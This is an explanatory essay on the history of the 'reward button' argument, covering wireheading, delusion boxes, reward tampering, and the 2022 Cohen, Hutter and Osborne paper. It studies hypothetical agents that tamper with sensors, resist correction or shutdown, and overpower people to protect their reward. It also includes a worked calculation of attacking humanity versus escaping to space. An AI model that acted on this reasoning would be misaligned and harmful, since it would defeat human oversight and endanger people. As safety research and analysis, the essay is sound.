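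Writing down a suitable utility function is also hard, so Dewey proposed "value learners". A value learner tries to maximize a utility function it doesn't know at first, and its designers tell it what counts as evidence about that function. The reward could be part of that evidence.

### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

In his debates with Yudkowsky, Hibbard had defended reinforcement as the way to make AI safe. By 2012 he accepted that reward-seeking agents would choose to delude themselves, so he was looking for an alternative. He began by examining his own motives. He could not see his dogs as he wrote, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen. He cared about how they were, not how they looked to him. He also watched films without mistaking them for real events.

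An agent with a model-based utility function works in a similar way. It learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then scores the state of the world that the model describes, so its observations matter only as evidence about that state. This is close to the remedy Dai had proposed in 2002. Hibbard showed how it could work in two small examples.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the world consists of three on-off variables that run through a cycle of seven states, with a 1 percent chance at each step that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent can see two of the variables and scores a point whenever it correctly states the value of the third. It can also use a delusion box to overwrite what it sees. Hibbard proved that this agent leaves the box off, because it has to keep watching the two visible variables to know the hidden one. With the box on, it would miss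 any errors in the cycle. The chance that none has occurred falls to 37 percent after 100 steps, so its answers would get worse.

He acknowledged that the result covers only examples, not a broad class of agents, and that it relies on some randomness in the world. Without randomness, an agent with an accurate model would have no reason to keep observing the world.

The harder problem, which Dai had expected, is attaching the goal to something in the agent's model, because the designers must define the utility function before the agent has learned that model. Hibbard suggested that they supply a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and that an algorithm then find whatever matches it in the learned model. He assumed that such algorithms exist and accepted that the agent may fail if nothing matches. In his example, the description "the variable that I cannot see" matches exactly one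 thing. In a hospital, however, "John Smith is healthy" might match either the state of John Smith's body or his medical records, and an agent that settled on the records would have a reason to falsify them.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) granted that the agent needs an accurate model, but replied that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures than wireheading. His example was that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair answer about ordinary mistakes, which tend to show up as wrong predictions. It is less convincing about the medical records, because an agent with an accurate model can predict everything correctly and still pursue the wrong part of it.

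### Value reinforcement learning

Hutter returned to the question in a paper with Tom Everitt of the Australian National University. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) opens with an agent that gets a reward of 1 for winning at chess and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win, they wrote, but a sufficiently intelligent one will see that it can modify its sensors to report the maximum reward. The paper treats wireheading as what a sufficiently intelligent reward maximizer will do, whereas Hutter's 2005 book had expected AIXI probably not to hack its reward, at least where no humans were giving it.

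Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep the main advantage of rewards: people can steer an agent without writing down everything they want. In their design, the agent uses the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, much as Dewey had suggested. In chess, for example, a judge looks at the board and sends a reward that reflects how good the position is, and the agent gradually learns what makes a position good.

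Everitt and Hutter proved that an agent that uses rewards as evidence of how good a position is, but takes every reward at face value, ranks its actions exactly as a reward maximizer does. If it fakes a reward of 1, it concludes that the position must be worth 1.

They therefore added a constraint. For each action it considers, the agent predicts which reward its sensor will report and which reward the resulting position deserves, given its current beliefs about value. It may take the action only if the two predictions match. Suppose the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1, and the agent has no idea which positions are good. It then gives each reward a one-in-three chance of being the deserved one. But it is certain that a rewired sensor would report 1, so the predictions differ and it may not rewire the sensor. An ordinary move is allowed, because the agent is as unsure of what the sensor will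 report as it is of what the position deserves.

Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your opinion about whether there is milk, though seeing the milk should. If you plan to hold a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door, you know in advance that you will see milk, whether or not there is any in the fridge.

Among the actions that pass the test, the value of an action *a* becomes

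$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

Here *s* ranges over the possible resulting states of the world, *B* gives their probabilities, *u* ranges over the possible utility functions, and *C* is the agent's belief about which of them is the true one. The reward no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. The design is attractive partly because nobody has to list the possible ways of tampering or look inside a neural network to find out whether it believes it is tampering.

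The guarantee requires the agent's two sets of beliefs to agree whenever the sensor is working properly, and Everitt and Hutter left open how designers could reliably arrange this. If the beliefs about value are badly wrong, the test could forbid harmless actions, and the paper assumes that at least one action always passes. It also assumes that the reward becomes false only when the agent deliberately makes it so, which leaves out broken sensors and meddling by other people. Finally, the agent in the theorem acts once and receives one reward, whereas the reward-button argument is about an agent that plans over a long life.

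*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) deals with agents that can rewrite their own goals. It formalizes Omohundro's argument that an agent will want its future self to pursue its present goal, since that makes the goal more likely to be achieved. The argument holds only if the agent foresees the effects of rewriting itself and judges them by its present goal. Designers who forget about self-modification are likely to build an agent that fails one of these conditions. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018), Everitt and Hutter collected the known ways in which a reward learner's aims can differ from its designers', including wireheading and delusion boxes, and described ways to remove each one.

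### Tampering with the reward function

Between 2019 and 2021, Everitt and Hutter worked with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind on a framework that would cover most of these proposals. In their framework, a reward function is usually a computer program that takes in information about the world and outputs a reward. They distinguished rewriting this program from feeding it false inputs, such as by holding a photograph of a tidy room in front of the agent's camera.

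To find out whether an agent has a motive to do either, they drew diagrams of cause and effect, with arrows from the agent's actions through parts of the world to its rewards. However capable an agent is, it can have an instrumental goal of influencing something (that is, influencing it as a means to reward) only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from an action to a reward. A path shows only that the motive is possible, and the agent may not have it.

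The remedy for rewriting the program is to have the agent score its plans with the program as it stands now. At step *k*, a standard agent maximizes the sum on the left, and the redesigned agent maximizes the sum on the right:

$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

$S_t$ is the state of the world at step *t*, and $\Theta_t$ represents the reward function's settings at that step. Suppose the machine considers changing its reward program so that every room scores 1. The standard agent predicts a long series of 1s. The redesigned agent scores the same future with its current program and gives it a 0 because the workshop is a mess. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimization and trace it to Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs. Dewey had given Welch essentially the same answer.

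This remedy for tampering can give the agent a new reason to resist people. If the agent takes account of later changes to its reward function, it will predict that a future self with a different function would undo its work. It will therefore protect its present function from everyone, including users who want to correct a mistake. An agent could instead plan as if it would keep its present reward function, whatever happens to that function. Such an agent neither seeks nor resists changes, but it also does nothing to protect the function from accidents.

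Everitt and colleagues compared the designs in a small grid world where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially has an error, giving +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. The agent can also flip the signs itself by visiting two other squares.

| Design | What the best agent of this kind does |
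|---|---|
| Standard reward maximizer | Sets both numbers to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current function and plans for later changes | Avoids the user, leaves the numbers alone and collects rocks |
| Uses its current function and ignores later changes | Doesn't avoid the user, leaves the numbers alone and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's corrections as evidence of what the user wants | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
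| Follows the reward function that a harmless policy would have led to | Works out that the user would have chosen diamonds, and collects them |

The last two designs avoid tampering because the agent's behavior can't change the goal it is trying to learn. But an agent that wants to know what its user really thinks may go to undesirable lengths to find out, and Everitt and colleagues give the example of forceful interrogation. Its designers also have to specify in advance how the user's behavior relates to the user's wishes. The agent in the last row doesn't need that specification, but it may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the harmless policy.

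The designs that use the current reward function assume that the function is private, so that it affects the world only through what the agent does. If other people could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. The function must also score states of the world and not its own later settings. If the agent plans for later changes to the function, the designs also assume that the settings reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter them just to learn from the user's reaction.

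### Tampering with the inputs

None of this stops an agent from feeding its reward function false information. Today's reward program and tomorrow's will both give full reward for a photograph of a tidy room. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. In another version of their grid world, the agent can see only four squares and can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its lens. It gets the highest reward by filling its view with them and walking to the goal area.

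One remedy is to base reward on the agent's full history of actions and observations, so that the reward function can withhold reward if the agent has tampered with its sensors. Everitt and colleagues showed that a suitable reward function exists for any task that some fixed policy reliably performs. But their proof uses a function that rewards only that policy, and they admit that anyone who could write such a function would usually do better to program the policy directly.

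Hibbard proposed the more practical remedy, a reward function that scores the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image. A machine that has taped a photograph over the lens still believes the room is a mess, so it gets no reward.

For this to work, the reward function must be able to read the agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent stores its confidence as two numbers. The pair (0.9, 0.1) might mean in one model that the agent is 90 percent sure the room is tidy, and in another that it is 90 percent sure the room is a mess. A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behavior in the second. The agent's observations must also show, at least sometimes, whether it has done the task. If the reward function misreads some beliefs, the agent may find a way to hold those beliefs.

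The best argument for these designs is that they don't require people to outwit the agent. Everitt and colleagues expected a sufficiently capable agent to defeat locks and encryption, but an agent with no motive to tamper would not gain one by becoming more capable. They concluded that an agent that combines belief-based rewards with the current-function design, and ignores later changes, would have no instrumental goal of tampering under reasonable assumptions. Someone who accepts this can agree that AIXI would seize its reward button but deny that anyone needs to build a machine like AIXI. The designs were not yet ready for use. Everitt and colleagues named practical algorithms and experimental tests as the next step, and did not try to solve the problem of choosing a good reward function.

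Michael Cohen rejected the remedy for input tampering in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay he wrote after his 2022 paper with Hutter and Osborne. He argued that the remedy requires a known environment, so designers would have to give the agent a perfect model of the world by hand, which nobody can do. Without such a model, he expected that an agent using its current reward function would create other agents, which would gain power and make sure that the first agent received whatever observations scored best.

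Cohen's statement of the objection goes too far, because Everitt and colleagues explicitly discuss unknown environments and allow the agent to learn its predictive model. But Cohen is right that learning brings back the difficulty Hibbard had with descriptions. Designers can't write a program to interpret beliefs whose form they don't know in advance. They could train the program on examples that people have labeled, but the labels would have to reach the agent by some physical route, and the agent might gain by controlling that route. So the remedy works in theory for an agent whose beliefs people can read, but nobody had shown how to build a highly capable agent of that kind.

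Cohen agreed more than his tone suggests with Everitt and colleagues about the other kind of tampering, in which an agent changes its reward function. He called this a "phantom" problem for agents that plan with a model of the world. If the designers build the reward function into the planner, the agent doesn't need to model it as something its actions could change, so it won't try to change it.

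### Hutter's name on the takeover argument, 2020

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) had earlier proposed a different kind of remedy in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. They kept the agent's goal of maximizing reward but limited what the agent could gain from power. Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in observations and rewards. It maximizes only the rewards of the current episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps give no reward. By the time the agent can affect the outside world, it can no longer gain any of the reward it maximizes.

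Yudkowsky had recalled Hutter proposing an AIXI that cared about only the next few seconds. Cohen and colleagues' 2020 agent is also short-sighted, but it is more useful because it can plan to the end of an episode. They proved that it would eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions, and argued that in the long run it would probably be indifferent to power outside the room. No real computer could run it, since it has to consider an enormous number of models of the whole world. The operator is also in the room, and sealing the door doesn't remove the reason Hutter gave in 2005 for an agent to manipulate or threaten its teacher.

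The paper's introduction gives the motivation for the work. If a reward-learning agent took over the world and secured its position by "neutralizing all intelligent threats to it (read: people)", it could give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its life. The authors called hijacking the reward "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave". Citing Ring and Orseau, they added that people can't make AIXI do whatever task they choose, because it eventually degenerates into reward hijacking.

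Hutter had denied in 2012 saying that AIXI would kill its users, but he later co-wrote a paper that reached nearly that conclusion. The paper's claim about neutralizing people came mainly from earlier writers, including Bostrom, and the paper did not prove it.

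## Why an agent that controls its reward would still overpower people: the books and their critics

An agent that has seized its reward button already gets the most reward it can at every step, so it needs some further reason to act against people. The formal papers of the 2010s did not prove that it has one. Nick Bostrom, Bill Hibbard and Stuart Russell each addressed the question in a book. Other writers accepted that the agent would seize the button but thought it might then sit still or go away.

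### The books by Bostrom, Hibbard and Russell

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, discussed an AI whose goal is to maximize the discounted total of its future reward signal. John Danaher, an academic who writes about technology, summarized the passage for the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of emerging technologies. In his summary, the AI could take over its own reward circuit and "clamp" the signal at full strength. It would then try to control all available resources to serve that signal, much as an addict devotes time and ingenuity to the next fix. Bostrom calls this kind of failure infrastructure profusion, in which the AI builds an enormous apparatus in pursuit of a goal that looked modest.

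An AI that controls its reward signal can't raise it above the maximum, but it still has reason to prevent interruptions, because its goal counts reward at every future moment. Spare parts, power supplies and defenses all make an interruption less likely, so the AI has a use for far more than the reward circuit.

Bostrom gave a related argument that an AI that has to make a million paperclips would have reason to keep going after reaching a million. A sensible reasoner never gives exactly zero probability to having miscounted, so the AI can always slightly improve its chances of success by making more. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describe a version in which the AI has an incentive to turn the whole planet into a machine for counting paperclips. The argument applies only partly to reward. A reward maximizer doesn't have to wonder whether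 it has received its reward, because it perceives the reward, but it can't be sure of future rewards, however much it has already received.

Hibbard was more concerned with what happens to the people who give the reward. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he admits that his 2001 proposal to reinforce an AI's behavior with human expressions of happiness is open to the corruption that Hutter and Dewey had described, because the AI might alter people to make them express more happiness. One of his drawings shows a robot that first earns its reward by helping a man with his work, then operates on the man's brain so that the reward comes whether or not it helps.

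Hibbard's remedy is to judge the future by the values people have now. The AI learns a model of each person's present values and uses it to score simulated futures from 0 to 1. Brain surgery would change only how the man's future self scores that world, not how his present self does, so the AI gains nothing by operating. The AI averages the scores of everyone alive at the start, and Hibbard kept his earlier safeguard that the dead count as maximally unhappy.

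Hibbard also thought that films about wars with machines misled people about how they might lose control. He expected AI to defeat humans "with brains rather than brawn", perhaps by stirring up hatred among them or tricking them out of their money, and he thought people might never learn what was causing their troubles. So an agent could disempower people without killing anyone. This makes the third step of the argument easier to satisfy, because an agent that reliably controls the person at the button is as safe from her as one that has locked her out.

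Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, located the mistake in the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning. In slides for a conference talk, Russell (2017) wrote that because rewards come from the environment in any real problem, the agent "hijacks the reward-generating mechanism". Russell proposed treating reward signals as information about what people want. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes this approach in connection with *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell's book for general readers. Russell argued that robots pursuing a reward function will be ruthless and will try to stop people from switching them off, whereas robots unsure what people prefer will look to people for guidance.

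An example with invented numbers shows why uncertainty matters. Suppose a robot believes its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. If it goes ahead regardless, the expected result is −2. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it leaves the switch to her, and she knows whether the plan is good, she stops it only if it is bad, and the expected result is 6. The robot therefore does best by letting her decide. Russell's slides include the general theorem that it is in such a robot's interest to allow people to switch it off.

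The benefit disappears if the robot is certain that its plan is good, and it shrinks if the owner often misjudges. A machine that maximizes the reward signal itself gets no such benefit, because being switched off ends its reward whether or not the owner is right about the plan. Russell's argument is thus a reason to build a different kind of machine, and he concedes that a plain reward maximizer would resist being switched off.

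### Staying put, leaving or attacking

The psychologist Steven Pinker objected to all such scenarios. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide written for a reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes his complaint that they attribute the psychology of an "alpha male" to any intelligent system, although "being smart is not the same as wanting something". This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks intelligence brings ambition, but the reward-button argument doesn't depend on that belief. It starts from an agent that aims at reward, for which power over people is a means of keeping it. Pinker's point matters more for that starting assumption, since being smart leaves open what a system will aim at.

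Laurent Orseau, who had analyzed the delusion box with Mark Ring, expected such an agent to be indifferent to people. In an interview for Alexander Kruel's *Interview series on risks from AI*, which began in 2011, he said that once people can't threaten the agent or force it to do things their way, it can pursue its own goal without considering them and "will only consider us as tools". His answer leaves open what the agent would do with people it has no use for. Participants in online debates about AIXI saw three possibilities. The agent could hold down its button and do nothing else until its power ran out, build a spaceship and press the button somewhere far away, or kill everyone so that nobody could ever switch it off.

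The argument that the agent would do nothing once its button is held down assumes that every plan then brings the same reward. This is true only if the risk of a later interruption is exactly the same whatever the agent does. AIXI gives some weight to every program that fits its history. In some of those programs, a person will come in next week and cut the wire unless a locked door keeps her out. In others, finding the door locked is what provokes her to break in. AIXI adds up all of these possibilities, and an exact tie between plans is very unlikely. It will therefore probably do something, but the existence of risk is not enough to show that it will attack.

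Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives this reasoning some support from decision theory. It found that even when an agent's desires are chosen at random, rational choice is biased toward options that leave less to chance. People who can switch the agent off make its future less certain, but fighting them would also be uncertain, and the agent could also reduce the risk by moving out of their reach.

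The strongest argument for leaving is that a machine in deep space with its button and a large power supply would have no rivals nearby, and people would have little reason to chase it, since its owners would have lost only an expensive machine. Suppose an attack on humanity has a 2 percent chance of failing and getting the agent destroyed, while leaving carries a 1 percent chance that someone eventually hunts it down. If success brings the same reward either way, the agent should leave.

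The comparison changes as the agent becomes more capable. If its attack would fail only once in a million times, a 1 percent risk of being pursued after leaving is far more dangerous. People who have built one superintelligence could also build another, which might be harder to outrun or might want the same resources. This reply is plausible, but it assumes that the agent is far more capable than everyone else. If the gap is smaller, attacking is riskier than leaving, and an agent that could leave without provoking anyone could easily avoid that risk.

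The agent might also want the resources that people use. If its reward can't exceed 1 per cycle, extra energy can't make any single reward larger, but it can power more cycles. The argument in the 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne depends on this competition for energy. How much energy the agent would want depends on its horizon. In the version of AIXI's formula with a fixed last cycle *m*, an agent with enough energy for *m* cycles needs more only as a reserve. An agent with no fixed end can always use more, and one that could run faster would fit more cycles into the same number of years.

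### How much protection is worth its cost

The usual reply to people who expect the agent to stop once it controls its reward is that it could always still lose the reward, so more protection is always worthwhile. Whether this is true depends on how far ahead the agent looks and what it must give up for that protection.

Suppose the agent holds its button and gets a reward of 1 per step. After each step there is a probability *h* that it loses the button for good. Its expected discounted reward is

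$$V(h)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(1-h)^t=\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-h)}.$$

Suppose an agent faces a risk of one in a thousand at each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it expects a total reward of 91, compared with 100 if there were no risk. Suppose also that it could remove the risk entirely by completing a project, but would get no reward and still face the danger while working on it. The project is worth doing only if it takes at most 8 steps. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, the agent expects 909 with the risk and 10,000 without it, and a project of up to 2,178 steps is worth doing.

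A short-sighted agent would ignore a small enough risk. If the risk is one in a million per step, the agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ would gain less than 0.01 by removing it, so it would not let go of the button for even one step to do so. The agent with $\gamma = 0.9999$ would still give up as many as 98 steps. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the largest risk that an agent would ignore gets smaller.

These figures assume that the agent has to stop collecting reward while it protects itself. But if it holds the button down with a brick, it can do both at once. AIXI's formula adds up rewards and subtracts nothing for effort, so any protection that doesn't reduce its reward is worth having, however little it helps. This is the best version of the reply, and it applies even to the agent with $\gamma = 0.99$, which gives hardly any weight to threats far in the future. The reply still doesn't justify an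 attack that is more likely to provoke people than to stop them.

A designer could limit the effort in several ways. *Superintelligence 12* mentions short horizons, goals that require few resources, and aversion to risk, all of which make large long-term investments less attractive. A penalty for each action would also help. If the penalty were 0.1, the agent would ignore any risk whose removal was worth less than 0.1.

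Another proposal is to have the agent aim for "enough" reward, such as a 95 percent chance of collecting 900 units. If holding the button down already gives it that chance, it has no reason to do more. Bostrom objects, in Danaher's summary, that nothing guarantees the AI will reach its 95 percent in a way people would find natural. A plan that involves seizing a power station might also meet the target, and the goal doesn't rule out any plan that does. But this shows only that such an agent might overpower people, whereas a maximizer has a positive reason to do so if the effort doesn't reduce its reward and it has a good chance of winning.

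Burden et al. question whether advanced AI has to be a maximizer. People are the most generally intelligent creatures we know of, and it isn't obvious that they choose their actions to maximize anything. Burden et al. leave open whether this will also be true of very intelligent machines. If it is, people could build such machines without building the kind of agent described in the calculation above.

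### The parts of itself that AIXI can't protect

One objection is specific to AIXI, which treats its own decision-making as something outside the world and so may fail to protect the hardware it runs on. An agent that would let someone erase its memory doesn't seem like much of a threat.

Orseau said this objection has limits in an interview published by Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. Even an agent in the ordinary framework can predict that a falling anvil will "kill" it, he said, because its sensors and limbs are part of the environment. It can foresee that after the anvil lands, it will receive no information or reward and its actions will have no effect. Orseau said the ordinary framework is safe to use as long as one can assume that the agent's brain never breaks, ages or is affected by drugs, heat or magnetic fields.

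In the workshop, the person might cut the reward wire or smash the camera, and AIXI can represent either event as a change in what it will perceive. It can learn about loose wires from ordinary experience and take precautions. AIXI could also predict that she will open the case and alter the memory chip, just as it predicts changes in other objects, but it would still assume that its future actions will follow its usual rule. It would therefore see no reason to give up even a little reward to protect the chip, unless damage to chips had some other effect on its reward.

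AIXI's blind spot gives people some ways to stop it, but the agent could still act against anyone who threatens the wire. The objection is also much weaker against other designs. An agent that never protects its own memory will tend to break, which gives its builders a reason to correct the flaw. Orseau expected advanced AIs to face a huge number of attempts to hack and modify them, and thought both the agents and their designers should be aware that source code isn't stored safely outside the world. He and Ring had already worked on a framework without a boundary between agent and world. In it, the problem is to find the arrangement of bits in a block of computer memory that would lead to the best future, given that the world itself runs those bits and can change them.

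### Death as a reward of zero

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found that AIXI's mathematics already contains a way to represent death. Some of the programs that AIXI considers run forever without printing the next percept. As a result, the probabilities it gives to all possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. The shortfall is

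$$L=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid\text{history},a),$$

where $\nu$ is a model of the environment, *a* is the next action and *e* ranges over the percepts that might follow it. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the shortfall is 0.03. Martin and colleagues interpret this as a 3 percent chance that the agent dies, since an agent that gets no further percept can take no further action.

They proved that a reward maximizer behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0 at every step. The agent needs no explicit concept of death or of its own body to behave this way. The result partly makes up for AIXI's incomplete model of itself, but it doesn't help the agent account for damage that would leave it running with altered memory.

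Because death is always worth 0, subtracting 1 from every reward can make death the agent's best outcome. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the same subtraction doesn't change which policy is best. Suppose that an agent has ten steps left and can earn 0.8 per step by one plan and 0.5 by another. The totals are 8 and 5, so death is the worst of the three outcomes. After the subtraction, the totals are −2 and −5. The first plan is still better than the second, but death is now better than both because it is still worth 0.

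Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its true environment avoids any action that means certain immediate death, provided that rewards are never negative and some other action leads to reward. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. The first result shows that the agent has a motive to stay on. But it doesn't involve people or an off switch, so it doesn't show whether the agent would stay on by avoiding hazards or by overpowering someone.

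The choice of reward scale affects the reward-button argument. On a scale from −1 to 0, the most an agent can get from its button is 0 forever, which is no better than being dead. It would lose nothing by being switched off, so it would have no reason to resist being switched off. Someone who took back the button and gave it −1s would still be a threat, but the agent could escape by switching itself off.

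Martin and colleagues tentatively suggested that designers could use this as a tripwire. An agent built to seek death would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself into something dangerous. Unlike most tripwires, this one doesn't require designers to state a forbidden condition that a clever agent can't get around. But they acknowledged that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge. Burden et al. describe a related problem from earlier work on shutdown buttons. If a system values shutdown too highly, it may behave so badly that its overseers have to press the button. A suicidal agent that can't shut itself down might threaten someone who can.

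The paper's other main result concerns what AIXI learns by surviving. Suppose it starts out giving equal probability to two hypotheses, one in which it faces a 10 percent risk of death at every step and an otherwise identical one with no risk. Its initial estimate of the danger is 5 percent per step. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the risky hypothesis a probability of 11 percent, and its estimate of the danger falls to about 1 percent. After 50 steps, the estimate is about 0.05 percent. This happens even if the risky hypothesis is true, because only the agent's death would be decisive evidence for it, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues proved that in the long run AIXI's estimate of the risk goes to zero along the course of action it actually follows.

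An AIXI that has run for a long time without trouble therefore has less reason to attack. If a person has stood beside the off switch for years without using it, the agent will come to think she is very unlikely to use it tomorrow. But this evidence covers only the kind of behavior the agent has tried. In an example from the paper, one action is always safe and another means jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets any evidence that jumping is safe, and it goes on believing that it might die if it did. Similarly, an agent that has only ever tidied the workshop has learned little about what the person would do if it reached for her reward button. It could still expect her to go for the switch, so a plan to take the button might begin by overpowering her.

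## The 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, based the reward-button argument on an agent's uncertainty about what its reward depends on. An agent that has only ever tidied a workshop, for example, can't be sure whether its reward depends on the tidy floor or on the button. They argued that a capable agent would run an experiment to find out, that the result would favor the button, and that the agent would then have reason to stop people from interfering.

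The paper appeared in *AI Magazine* on August 29, 2022. Cohen was a doctoral student at Oxford, where he worked with Osborne, and Hutter was a senior scientist at DeepMind. The three also wrote a short account for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. Cohen defended the argument at more length in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* and in an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

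### The magic box

People often make mistakes when they give rewards. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne set this problem aside by imagining a magic box that always correctly displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody can write a program that describes the whole real world, so the agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect the reward.

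After a while, the agent has a long record of rewards and several models that fit it equally well. In the model Cohen calls "distal" (far), the reward equals the number on the box, and in the "proximal" (near) model, it equals the number the camera reads. There are others, such as one in which the reward equals the number that travels down a particular wire. All of them predict the same reward as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

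The two hypotheses lead to very different actions, though. An agent that believed the far hypothesis would try to raise the number on the box, which it could do only by improving the world. An agent that believed the near hypothesis could get the same reward by showing the camera a 1.

To find out which hypothesis is right, the agent can hold a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.7 and the paper shows 0.2. The agent receives 0.2, because its reward is whatever the program reads from the image. It then drops the far hypothesis and tries to maximize the number that the camera reads.

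No reward the agent sees in this test could contradict the near hypothesis, because everything it learns about its goal arrives through the camera. In a second version of the abstract, on the journal's website, Cohen and colleagues write that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". The message is the reward, and the referent is the state of the world it was supposed to report. The agent is right about where its reward comes from. Its builders meant the reward to be about the box, but the agent's data doesn't include that intention.

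One of the podcast's hosts suggested that the builders could run the paper test themselves during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the builders would need a signal for this, such as a button that marks a reward as false. The near hypothesis would then become "the reward is what the camera reads, unless someone has pressed the button". This would fit the data again but be more complicated. Cohen thought it was worth finding out whether enough such additions could make an agent dismiss the hypothesis.

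### When the test is worth its cost

Even a small probability that the near hypothesis is true can justify the test. To use invented numbers, suppose the agent has 10,000 steps left, the box usually shows 0.7, and the test takes ten steps. At worst, the agent gets no reward during the test and so loses 7. If the near hypothesis is true, the agent can show the camera a 1 for the remaining 9,990 steps, gaining 0.3 on each, or about 2,997 in total. The test therefore raises expected reward if the agent gives the near hypothesis a probability above roughly 0.23 percent.

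Whether the agent starts with that much doubt depends on how complicated the near hypothesis is. AIXI halves a hypothesis's starting weight for every additional bit needed to write it down. By that rule, the agent in the example would run the test if the near hypothesis were 8 bits longer than the far one, but not if it were 9 bits longer. Each doubling of the agent's remaining life allows about one more bit. Even with a billion steps left, the agent would not run the test if the near hypothesis were 26 bits longer, which is only about three characters of ordinary text. So the argument holds only if the two hypotheses are almost equally simple for the agent.

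### The six assumptions

Cohen's essay lists the paper's assumptions, which in slightly simpler words are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent will be at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about how its unknown environment works.
2. When an advanced agent plans under uncertainty, it is likely to understand what learning costs and what it brings, and to act rationally on that understanding.
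3. An advanced agent is not likely to have a large built-in bias toward the far hypothesis and against the near one.
4. Experiments that could separate the two hypotheses are possible, and they cost little according to both.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible.

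The argument needs Assumption 1 because the agent must think of the near hypothesis before it can test it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne support the assumption with the example of an agent that talks to a depressed patient. Such an agent could hardly outdo a human therapist unless it formed equally good hypotheses about what causes the patient's depression and what might relieve it. Those hypotheses are about the patient, but the argument needs an agent that also forms hypotheses about the source of its own reward and acts on them in order to get reward. Alex Turner denies that training generally produces such agents, and Cohen's essay replies to him at length.

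Assumption 2 rules out an agent that thinks of the near hypothesis but never looks into it. Cohen defends the assumption by saying that an agent could hardly be extremely competent if it chose badly what to learn about. The best reason to doubt it is a theoretical agent he designed, which avoids unfamiliar actions and so wouldn't run the test. Developers might also make the assumption false by accident. When they train language models with rewards, they often add a penalty for straying too far from the way people write, and a model under a strong enough penalty might never try anything as odd as the sheet of paper. Cohen expects developers to rely on the penalty less as reinforcement learning overtakes human performance.

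Cohen makes his largest concession about Assumption 3. If an agent has only ever seen chessboards and played chess, he thinks it probably will have a huge bias toward the far hypothesis. "Reward comes from winning at chess" is a short description. A description of the near hypothesis has to include the Earth, a computer that simulates chess games and a memory cell that records who won, which takes far more than 26 extra bits. The agent would also have trouble testing the hypotheses, since it can only move chess pieces. For Cohen, it matters whether the agent knows of a world beyond the board, whereas Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper opens with a chess agent that becomes intelligent enough to modify its own sensors.

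Cohen's concession extends beyond games to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaTensor, which looks for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). Both do useful work inside small artificial worlds. But Cohen argues that people had to identify those worlds as worth exploring, and that a very advanced agent could do this better, so its operators would have little reason to confine it to such a world. He also expects developers to start many advanced agents from models that already know a great deal about the world. For an agent that has to understand cameras and computers anyway, the near hypothesis adds very little complexity.

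His claim about the models is well supported. Developers now build agents on language models that contain detailed information about how computers, cameras and reinforcement learning work. His prediction about operators is less certain, because a company might keep an agent in a small world for safety. In any case, Assumption 3 will hold for some agents and fail for others, so the argument can't apply to all advanced AI.

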